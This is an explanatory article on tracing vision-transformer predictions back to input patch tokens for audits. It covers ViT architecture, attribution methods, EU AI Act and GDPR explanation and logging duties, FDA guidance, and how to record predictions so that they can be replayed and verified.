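# Tracing the predictions of deployed vision models back to input tokens for audit

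## What it means to trace a prediction to input tokens

Tracing a prediction to input tokens means working out which pieces of an image a vision model's output depended on. A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as the species of an animal or the presence of a tumour. Many current models are vision transformers, which *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) calls a dominant architecture for image recognition. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers called a token, and computes its output from the tokens. A trace is a list of scores showing how much each input token contributed to one prediction.

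Auditors want traces because a model can give a correct output for the wrong reason. Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays correctly reports pneumonia. The score may have come from the lungs, or from a metal marker that one hospital places in the corner of its films. If it came from the marker, the model will do badly at a hospital without the marker. Accuracy on the first hospital's images looks the same in both cases, but a reliable trace might tell them apart.

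### One image, from pixels to logits

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the design, and most later models keep its outline. They trained on images 224 pixels high and 224 wide. Squares of 16 pixels a side fit into such an image 14 times in each direction, so the number of squares, or patches, is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196$$

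Each patch holds 256 pixels with three colour values apiece, 768 numbers in all. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix and gets a vector of fixed length, which is the patch's token. (In ViT-Base, the smallest version in the paper, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, that vector happens to have 768 entries as well.)

The matrix is the same for every patch, so a token does not yet encode where its patch was. The model therefore adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to one place in the grid. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) shows from the equations that attention can treat two identical patches, such as two squares of cloudless sky, differently only because of their position embeddings. The model then adds a class token in front of the 196 patch tokens. This vector belongs to no patch and starts out the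 same for every image.

The 197 vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention step and a token-wise step. In the attention step the layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it multiplies the query of $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and turns the results into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h})}$$

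Here $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to 1 over $j$, and the update for token $i$ is the weighted sum of all the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Each layer of ViT-Base does this 12 times in parallel, with different learned matrices, and each parallel copy is called a "head". The token-wise step is a small neural network (an MLP) that the layer runs on every token separately, so information moves between tokens only in the attention step.

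Neither step overwrites a token. The layer adds each result to the vector that was already there, an arrangement known as a residual connection:

$$z' = \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

Layer normalisation (LN) rescales each vector before each step. At the end of ViT-Base, a token's vector is its original vector plus the outputs of 24 steps.

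After the last layer, the model multiplies only the class token by one more matrix to get one raw score, or logit, per class. A softmax (the same exponential formula as for the attention weights) then turns the logits into probabilities. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) still describes a class token as the typical arrangement, though some models average the patch tokens instead. Most vision transformers also share the patch projection followed by attention layers, according to *What DINO saw* (2026).

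### From a token number back to pixels

To interpret a score for token 87, an auditor needs to convert the token's number to a location in the image. Patches are numbered row by row from the top left, with 14 in each row, and patch, row and column numbers all start at 0. Since 87 = 6 × 14 + 3, token 87 is in row 6, column 3. Each patch is 16 pixels on a side, so row 6 begins at pixel 6 × 16 = 96 and column 3 at pixel 3 × 16 = 48. The patch therefore covers pixels 96 to 111 down and 48 to 63 across.

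The same token number refers to a different part of the image when the image resolution or patch size changes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues usually fine-tuned at 384 pixels and kept the patch size the same, while two of the models that Izadi and colleagues test use 14-pixel patches.

| Image side | Patch side | Grid | Tokens | Token 87 | Pixels down | Pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 16 | 14 × 14 | 196 | row 6, column 3 | 96–111 | 48–63 |
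| 224 | 14 | 16 × 16 | 256 | row 5, column 7 | 70–83 | 98–111 |
| 384 | 16 | 24 × 24 | 576 | row 3, column 15 | 48–63 | 240–255 |

The class token occupies position 0 in the model's sequence, so patch token 87 is at position 88. Code that ignores this offset moves every score one patch to the right, or from the end of one row to the start of the next. This mistake is easy to make, and the resulting heat map still looks plausible.

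The pixel positions in the table refer to the image that reached the model, which often differs from the uploaded image. If the software first halved the width and height of a 448 by 448 pixel photograph, token 87 in the table's first row corresponds to pixels 192 to 223 down and 96 to 127 across in the photograph. All 256 pixels in a patch share one score, so a token trace cannot separate a small lesion from the healthy tissue in the same patch.

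### Three things called traceability

A search for "traceability" in AI mostly turns up work on subjects other than tracing predictions to input tokens. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between logical entities, especially between a predecessor and its successor. That definition fits nearly any pair of things, and people have used the word for at least three different pairs.

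Traceability most often means linking a system's behaviour to the records behind it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a behaviour at a given time, and notes that standards and EU law increasingly call for it. *Traceability*, a glossary entry from the technology research institute Envisioning, describes a paper trail kept with experiment trackers, data versioning systems and model registries. The related tradition of "decision provenance", a term that *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) attributes to Singh, Cobbe and Norval, also follows data as it moves between organisations.

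Other researchers trace predictions to training data. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) logs what happens to every training sample during preprocessing and training, and estimates how far each sample pushed the model towards or away from a given prediction. It secures the logs with cryptographic hashes so that nobody can edit them unnoticed. In this kind of work, "tokens" can mean text from the training set rather than a user's input. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), for example, traces the outputs of a language model "back to trillions of training tokens".

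Tracing, in this sense, connects one prediction to the input that produced it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the word this way, for the image and prompt tokens behind an answer. The more common name is feature attribution. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare it with data attribution, which scores training examples, and component attribution, which scores neurons, layers and other internal parts of the model. They argue that all three methods rely on the same few techniques and differ mainly in what they score.

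Chen and colleagues would not call input tracing traceability, which for them means reconstructing how a pipeline used its data. They use explainability for interpreting a model's decisions, and Envisioning makes much the same distinction. The distinction seems fair as terminology, but the two are hard to separate in an audit, because a trace from the wrong model version or a differently cropped image is of a different prediction. Tracing a prediction to its input tokens requires good records of that prediction, but not the lineage of the training data. That lineage helps with the later question of why the model learned to respond to the hospital's marker.

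"Traceability processing" has no fixed meaning in any of these literatures, so a reader who finds it in a contract or specification should ask which of the three jobs it covers. For auditing a vision model, it is most useful to take the term as covering the whole chain from a stored prediction to a tested statement about the parts of the image that produced it.

### What "contributed" means

Izadi and colleagues define a trace for a classifier $f$ that maps an image $x$ to a list of class scores. For a target class $y$, an attribution method assigns each of the image's $N$ patches $p_i$ a number $A(p_i)$ that measures its contribution to $f(x)_y$, and these $N$ numbers are the trace. Each trace is therefore specific to one image, one model and one class, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat has one trace for "dog" and another for "cat". The trace also depends on whether $f(x)_y$ is a logit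 or a probability, since a patch can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the logit of "cat".

The "contribution" of a patch to a logit is used in at least three senses. It can mean sensitivity, which is how fast the logit changes when the patch changes very slightly, as measured by a gradient. It can mean a share of the score, with all the shares adding up to the output, a property that *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) lists as the axiom of completeness. Or it can mean the effect of removal, which is how far the logit falls when the patch is covered and the model is run again.

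These can differ greatly, even in a toy model. Suppose the head patch of a dog photograph carries 4 units of evidence and the ear patch carries 2, and the logit for "dog" is the sum of the evidence, capped at 4. The full image has 6 units, so the logit is 4.

| Meaning | Head patch | Ear patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to a small change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the score | 3 | 1 | 4 |
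| Effect of removal | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The sensitivities are zero because the evidence is well above the cap, so a small change to either patch leaves the logit unchanged. Removing the head lowers the logit from 4 to 2, while removing the ear leaves it at 4. The shares depend on the method used to calculate them. One method adds the patches one at a time to an empty image and averages each patch's contribution over the possible orders. The head adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 3, while the ear adds 2 or 0, an average of 1. These averages are Shapley values, from game theory, which several attribution methods approximate. Integrated Gradients also splits the whole score, but it adds up gradients while both patches grow from nothing at the same rate, which gives about 2.7 for the head and 1.3 for the ear.

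Every row in that table is correct. The effect of removal shows that the model would still have predicted "dog" without the ear, but an auditor who used the same figure to decide whether the model uses ears at all would be misled. Izadi and colleagues point out that when several patches hold similar evidence, removing one changes little, so the method understates that patch's importance.

Zhang, Han and colleagues point to a more general explanation of such disagreements. Eight well-known attribution methods all approximate the model near one input with a simpler function, but they define "near" and measure the approximation error differently. Two of them can therefore give conflicting traces of the same prediction even if neither has a bug. A statement such as "the model relied on the marker" is incomplete without the name of the method and a definition of "relied".

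### Why a late token need not describe its own patch

Tracing a prediction to input tokens is difficult because attention mixes information between them. After the first layer, each token's vector is its previous value plus a weighted sum over the whole sequence. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so in principle every token now contains a little information from every patch. Convolutional networks, the older design for images, mix only neighbouring regions in each layer. A vision transformer can mix information across the whole image from the first layer, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already spread their weights over most of the image.

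Information from one input patch of ViT-Base can reach the class token at the output by 197¹¹ routes, more than 10²⁵, because it can sit in any of 197 tokens at each of the 11 intermediate stages. This count doesn't distinguish between attention heads. The residual connection keeps the original patch vector in the sum, which is one reason a late token can still describe its own patch, but the size of that term relative to the others isn't fixed.

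Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, show how stubborn the problem is, because they built a medical image classifier specifically to get around it. Their model does not read the prediction from the class token. It gives each last-layer patch token $e_N^i$ a learned weight $\alpha_i$ and adds the tokens up, so that the logit for class $c$ splits exactly into one term per token:

$$\ell_c = b_c + \sum_i \alpha_i W_c^{\top} e_N^i$$

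Here $W_c$ holds the classifier's weights for class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. Apart from that constant, the whole logit can be attributed to last-layer tokens. However, each of those tokens may carry information from anywhere in the image, so the position of an influential token does not establish which input region was responsible. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang add a second module that estimates where the information came from. They describe its result as approximate, with no guarantee of recovering the true causal contributions.

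A popular shortcut is to plot the class token's attention weights in the last layer as a heat map. This assumes that the model's summary of the image is a weighted average of patch features, so the weights show which patches mattered. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this "patch integration assumption" on four sizes of DINOv2, a widely used family of vision models, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. In the last attention step, they restricted the class token to patch tokens and compared the result with the normal output. The match was close to perfect in the two smaller models but broke down in the larger ones, because much of the information arrived through register tokens, extra tokens that hold information about the whole image. An auditor therefore can't assume the shortcut works on a large model because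 it worked on a small one from the same family.

Mixing is not always harmful. Izadi and colleagues observe that early layers mostly mix patches of the same object, which strengthens the evidence for a class without moving it far. Blending with the background comes later, so they apply their method to the first two thirds of the layers.

### The audit, and the order of the work

An audit is a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets stated criteria, according to the ISO wording reproduced in *Audit* by the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). An organisation may audit itself, as long as the auditors are not responsible for what they audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes an audit from auditability, meaning the features of a system that make an audit possible. A vision service that keeps no copy of its inputs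 has low auditability, even if its operator is honest.

Much of what is called an AI audit does not meet the definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. It concludes that they look more like evaluations than formal audits. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) warns of "audit washing", where an audit lends credibility to a system that does not deserve it. Traces seem well suited to this abuse, because a trace that highlights the lungs is reassuring whether or not the model used them.

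The current general standard, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), runs from initiating and planning an audit through collecting and verifying information to findings, conclusions, a report and follow-up. For a vision model in service, the tracing work inside that frame goes in this order:

1. Set the audit question. The auditor chooses the predictions and the class, and writes down what would count as a proper ground for the prediction. Legal duties may fix part of this.
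2. Keep the records. At the moment of each prediction the operator stores the input, the settings, the model version and the output, so that someone else can run the prediction again and check that the output matches.
3. Compute the trace, with a method whose meaning of "contributed" fits the question.
4. Test whether the trace is faithful, that is, whether its scores match what the output really depends on.
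5. Draw findings from many traces. One X-ray with a high score on the marker is an anecdote; the same pattern in a large share of one hospital's films is a finding.
6. Do all of this at the volume of a live service, where rerunning the model hundreds of times for every image is usually out of the question.

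## What an audit asks and what the law requires

Most audits of a vision model start from one of four questions. Why did this image get this result? Across many images, does the model rely on a spurious cue, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not a valid basis for the prediction? Does it rely on different evidence for different groups of people? Can a person affected by a decision contest it? A trace can help answer each question but is not enough on its own. The laws and guidance below don't require a trace, but several of their duties are hard to meet for an image model without something like it.

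### What a trace adds to each question

When a classifier marks an X-ray as pneumonia, a faithful trace shows which patches the score depended on. It doesn't show what the model responded to inside a patch, such as a shape, a texture or brightness. It also explains only the model's score, while the hospital acts on an alert. A score of 0.62 alerts the radiologist if the hospital's software uses a threshold of 0.60, but not if somebody has since raised it to 0.65, and the trace is identical in both cases. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that company logs often cover only an AI service's inputs and outputs, and leave out the model version, the thresholds and any post-processing. An auditor needs all of these to explain the alert.

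It may also be sensible to leave the trace until late in an investigation. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, Christian Debes, head of data analytics and AI at SPRYFOX, says most teams log a confident wrong answer and move on. His team first asks whether the fault lies in training or in the running system, then whether similar inputs fail too, then whether the model's confidence is well calibrated. They ask which parts of the input led to the answer only after these checks.

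Traces of several hundred films can show how often high scores fall on the hospital's metal marker. If they often do, the auditor has good reason to suspect that the model relies on this spurious cue. To confirm it, the auditor has to cover the marker and run the model again, and then needs labelled films from a hospital without the marker to measure how much this reliance reduces accuracy. Some cues have no specific location. If one hospital's scanner produces slightly darker films, the cue is in every patch, so no patch need stand out in the trace.

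An auditor can't tell from traces alone whether a model works equally well for different groups. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier's traces fall on the lesion for patients with light skin and on the surrounding skin for patients with dark skin. The difference could come from a fault in the model or from two clinics framing their photographs differently. Even when the traces match, a model can depend on the lesion in both groups and still miss 5% of melanomas in one and 15% in the other. The auditor therefore needs error rates for each group, which requires knowing which group each patient belongs to.

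In the EU that information is often sensitive personal data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), usually called the Omnibus, added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems. The article lets providers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias, but only if the use is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties any access to it. The bar on access appears awkward for an outside auditor, who may have to send tests to the provider or deployer and receive only the totals.

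To a layperson, a trace looks most useful for contesting a decision. Suppose webcam software flags a student for using a phone during a remote exam. A trace that attributes most of the score to the object in her left hand gives her something definite to dispute, because the object was a permitted calculator. But the trace doesn't show whether an examiner watched the video, what else counted against her, or who can reverse the decision. She also needs the footage, the university's account of how it decided, and an appeals procedure.

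### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including remote biometric identification (picking people out by their faces at a distance) and monitoring students for cheating in tests. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body, as most software that reads X-rays does. Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

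The duties on logging, interpretation and oversight apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The Omnibus set these later dates largely because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of October 2026 none of these duties applies yet, but a provider designing a system now would be unwise to ignore them.

If a provider has placed a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. The recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of the law) add that later units of the same model share the exemption. These duties would therefore not apply to an X-ray classifier that a private hospital buys in 2031 if the first unit of that model went on sale in July 2028 and the design is the same. Whether retraining on new films changes the "design" is open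 to dispute. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The duties may also shrink for Annex I products. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and to limit the Act's requirements there. The articles it may limit include 12, 13, 14 and 19. Machinery has left the main regime. The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, for systems such as a camera that stops a saw when it detects a hand.

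### Logs

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system once it is in service. The article uses the word "traceability" to mean a record of how the system functions, at a level "appropriate to the intended purpose".

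Only remote biometric identification gets a minimum list. Its logs must contain at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

An investigator could use these four items to establish which face image produced a match and who approved it. She could not reliably run the search again, because the list includes no model version, similarity score or threshold. She also could not study the people the system failed to recognise, because the duty to keep the input covers only matches.

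The Act has no such list for any other high-risk system, so on a plain reading the provider could log times, outputs and errors without ever keeping an image. This matters more for tracing than anything else in the Act, because nobody can compute a trace afterwards by any method without the pixels.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The provider's duty is in Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, and the deployer's is in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Six months is short for an appeal. If the student sits her exam in January 2028 and complains in September, a university that kept its logs for only the minimum period may have deleted everything by July. She could argue that six months does not suit the purpose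 of an exam system, but winning would not restore the deleted footage.

A standard is supposed to fill in the detail. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide for engineers, identifies it as prEN ISO/IEC 24970, a draft on AI system logging that will give concrete guidance on recording events. The prefix "pr" marks a European standard that is not yet final. Even the final version would give providers a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU had cited it in its Official Journal. A supplier who claims conformity with ISO/IEC 24970 should therefore have to name the edition and show the citation.

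### Interpreting outputs and human oversight

Two further articles come closer to requiring a trace. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If the X-ray classifier comes with heat maps, the provider must describe them. If it has none, the provider could argue from the phrase "where applicable" that there is nothing to describe.

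The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", and to override it. These overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A heat map might lead a radiologist to notice the marker in the corner, but it might also persuade her to accept a wrong answer because the lungs are highlighted in red.

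For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration and border work if they consider it disproportionate. A trace of the match could help the people confirming it, but the article doesn't require a particular tool. It requires that they have competence, training and authority.

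appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* takes a more generous view of what explanation techniques do for compliance, and lists them as directly providing the information on outputs that Article 13 describes. That is reasonable engineering advice. It identifies one way to comply, though, and a provider who offers validated accuracy figures, a list of known failure conditions and good training could make a respectable case with no trace at all.

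### Explanations for the person affected

The Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. A person can ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain a decision based on the system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For the flagged student, that means how much weight the flag carried and what else the university considered, whereas the trace covers only the flag itself.

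The right under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A patient whose X-ray was analyzed by a classifier therefore doesn't have this right unless the system also falls under an Annex III use, such as emergency triage.

The right's starting date is unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone the article. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A deployer who receives a request before then can argue that no system is yet legally high-risk, and it is unclear from the text whether that argument would succeed.

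An older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. When a decision with significant effects is fully automated, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result.

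That reasoning applies fairly well to images. Like a formula, a list of 196 patch scores is of no use to the student. A sentence such as "without the object in your left hand, the score would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.2 and the software would not have flagged you" is much closer to what the Court had in mind. The university can get those numbers by covering the object and running the model again. Of the meanings of "contributed" in the previous section, the effect of removal therefore fits the ruling best. However, the Court was ruling on credit data, and no court is bound to extend its suggestion to images.

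Under the ruling, a company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

The two rights are meant to fit together, since Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR right is strongest where no human takes a real part in the decision. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human takes part, and recital 171 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*) describes them as based "mainly" on the system's output. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) welcomed the new right but questioned its practical impact, and *The Right to Explanation* (2025) finds it structurally weak on enforceability and accountability. The X-ray patient's case supports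 these doubts. The GDPR right probably does not help her because her doctor makes the final decision, and neither does Article 86, because the classifier is a medical device.

### The FDA's guidance on medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale. Its most comprehensive guidance on these devices, a January 2025 draft, covers lifecycle management and marketing submissions. It recommends that makers describe the model's inputs and outputs, how they developed and validated it, how it performs in subgroups of patients, and how they will monitor it in use. Separate guidance from December 2024 lets a maker agree with the FDA in advance on future changes to the model, so two hospitals may lawfully run different versions of the same device. FDA guidance does not bind makers, and neither document requires patch-level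 traces for approval.

Adding a heat map to an X-ray classifier does not exempt it from FDA device regulation. US federal law exempts some clinical software if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images.

### Who must answer, and who holds the evidence

Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information but don't ensure accountability, because somebody else has to understand the information and act on it. Even a perfect trace changes nothing for the student unless the university has a duty to answer her and somebody can overrule the university.

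Under the AI Act the university, as deployer, answers to the student and must tell her that it is using the system. The provider answers mainly to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get documents through that authority under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus. This power covers information created or maintained under the Act, so it does not oblige anybody to compute a trace. If the documents are insufficient, however, the rights body can ask the authority to organise technical testing of the system. Such testing is probably the most likely way the Act would lead to a token-level trace that a company had not volunteered.

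Piernot makes the general point that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Here, the university may have the footage, while the provider has the model's weights and a cloud company has the server logs. The Act's wording adds to the problem, because the provider and deployer must each keep logs only "to the extent" that the logs are under their control. Logs that only the cloud company controls may fall outside both duties.

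The Act also does not clearly entitle a deployer to the weights. Under Article 25, a component supplier must agree in writing to give the *provider* the information and technical access the provider needs. The original provider of a system must give similar help to a company that turns it into a high-risk system and so becomes its provider, unless the original provider clearly ruled out that use. The Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. A university that only uses the software gets instructions and must negotiate for anything more. It can still cover parts of the image and query the model again, but it cannot use methods that need gradients unless the contract allows for them. If the model is openly published, anyone can download the weights, but the record of the version and settings in use that day goes missing.

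To search stored footage for a suspect using face recognition, police generally need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority, at the latest within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The deletion protects the person searched for, but it also removes the image that an auditor would need to find out why the system matched it.

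Better records of the model would still miss some failures. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. (Its "interaction trace" is a record of that joint work, not a trace to input tokens.) If an examiner clicks "confirm" on every flag without watching the video, the student's complaint is about the examiner's conduct, which a trace of the model would not reveal.

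### Enforceable duties or compliance on paper

The strongest case for using traces in enforcement comes from a part of Article 26 that does not concern explanation. A deployer with reason to consider that normal use of the system may present a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. Suppose an audit finds, and a test confirms, that an X-ray classifier depends on one hospital's marker. A hospital that uses the classifier could then hardly claim to have no such reason, so its vague duty to monitor the system would become a definite duty to stop using it. Diakopoulos makes the related point that the harder it is to attack an audit's method, the less room its target has to dispute what the findings mean.

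Unfortunately, the same rule gives hospitals an incentive not to trace predictions. A hospital that never traces them is less likely to find a reason to suspend use of the model, and because no text requires traces, nobody can easily fault it for not having them.

The opposite worry is that organisations will produce traces freely and use them for show. Debes expects that for many organisations compliance with the Act "will start as compliance theater", with documents that look thorough but don't help anyone audit the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies offering an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, and a retention policy as proof that they can retrieve a particular system's logs. A folder of heat maps could be misused in the same way, because it looks technical, few readers can challenge it, and the company chose which images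 to include.

Which side is right depends largely on who can check the trace. When the provider computes it, picks the examples and keeps the model private, the trace is an unverified claim. It becomes evidence against the provider's interest only if an outsider can choose the predictions, run the same model on the same inputs and get the same scores. Articles 12 to 14 don't guarantee outsiders the means to do this, so whether they can depends on contracts, on whether regulators ask for testing, and on which records the operator decides to keep.

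## Recording a prediction so that it can be replayed and verified

To trace a past prediction, an auditor has to replay the recorded model on the recorded input and check that the output matches the original. If it does, a trace computed during the replay is a trace of the original prediction. Otherwise, it is a trace of some other computation, such as a newer model's prediction or the same model's prediction on a slightly different crop. The auditor can't tell this from the heat map, because a trace from the wrong model looks just as convincing.

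### What to store

Each part of the record prevents a particular failure.

| Item | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The file exactly as it arrived, and its hash | Nobody can compute a trace |
| Decoding | Library and version, colour order, treatment of the rotation flag | The replay may run on a sideways picture, or one with red and blue swapped |
| Resizing and cropping | Sizes, order of steps, interpolation filter, crop position, normalisation constants | Patch scores land on the wrong part of the photograph |
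| Model | Hash of the weights file, exact version of the code | The auditor may trace the model's successor |
| Numerical settings | Precision, hardware, library versions, batch size | A harmless rounding difference looks like a different model, or the reverse |
| Output | Every logit, unrounded | The auditor can't check that the replay matched |
| Decision | Threshold, later processing steps, any human override | The trace explains a score but not the alert |

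A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single pixel of an image changes its hash. An operator who keeps only the hash of an X-ray can confirm that the hospital's copy is the same file, but can't rebuild the image if the hospital has lost it. A hash is also a much safer way to identify the weights than a version name, since a company can deploy new weights and still call them "v2.1".

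Many logs keep only the winning label, which makes the replay a weak check. If the record contains only "pneumonia", almost any competent chest X-ray model would reproduce it on a clear case. A full list of logits is far harder to match by accident, and for a model with 1,000 classes it takes only about 4 kilobytes.

It also helps to store a second hash, computed from the array of numbers that entered the model after decoding and resizing. If the file's hash matches but the array's does not, the fault lies in the preprocessing. If both match and the logits differ, the cause is the model or the arithmetic. However, the output of two versions of a JPEG decoder can differ by one brightness level in a handful of pixels, which is enough to change the second hash. An operator who has the space should keep the array too, which for a 224 × 224 RGB input is 150,528 values.

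The last row of the table is easy to overlook in video. If the exam software flags a student only when it detects a phone in 10 of 30 consecutive frames, even a complete record of one frame can't explain the flag. A service that drops or merges tokens to save time also has to record which patches each remaining token came from.

### From a patch back to the camera image

Suppose the student's webcam takes a photograph 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high. A common recipe shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central square of 224 by 224. Each pixel of the shrunken picture stands for $s = 1080/256 \approx 4.22$ pixels of the photograph in each direction, so the shrunken picture is about 455 pixels wide. The share of it that reaches the model is

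$$\frac{224 \times 224}{455 \times 256} \approx 0.43$$

The other 57% of the picture never enters the model.

The crop begins 16 pixels below the top of the shrunken picture and 115.5 pixels from its left edge. A point $x$ pixels across and $y$ pixels down in the crop therefore corresponds to this point in the photograph:

$$X = s\,(x + 115.5), \qquad Y = s\,(y + 16)$$

Token 87 covers pixels 48 to 63 across and 96 to 111 down in the crop. In the photograph, it covers roughly 690 to 757 across and 472 to 540 down, a square of about 67 pixels a side. The crop would start at 115.5, but code must use a whole pixel, so one library may start at 115 and another at 116. This difference shifts every patch by about 4 pixels in the photograph. The interpolation filter also blends neighbouring pixels, so each patch includes some information from just outside its edges.

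The model receives only the part of the photograph between about pixel 488 and pixel 1432 horizontally. If the student's phone is at pixel 300, no token contains it, so a trace cannot attribute the score to it, and whatever raised the score must be inside the crop. An auditor who lays the heat map over the full photograph should grey out the area outside the crop. Otherwise readers will assume that the model received that area and gave it no weight.

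Another common recipe resizes the whole photograph to 224 by 224 pixels without cropping. Each patch then covers a rectangle of the original 137 pixels wide and 77 high, and token 87 covers pixels 411 to 549 across and 463 to 540 down. This region doesn't overlap with the one from the first recipe, so an auditor who guesses the wrong recipe would point at the wrong object.

### Why a replay may not match exactly

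Even with a complete record, the replayed logits may differ from the recorded ones in the last few digits. A vision transformer does billions of additions per image, and because the computer rounds the results, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1000 gives 1000.4, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1000.8, which rounds to 1001.

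That order depends on factors users don't control. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum across thousands of parallel threads, and its software library chooses the split based on the size of the matrices and the type of chip. Batch size affects the size of the matrices, so it can change the order too. A busy server groups images from several users into one batch, so the same X-ray may get slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) states that the same model can give different logits on single and batched inputs, and reports that the deviations are structured, not purely random.

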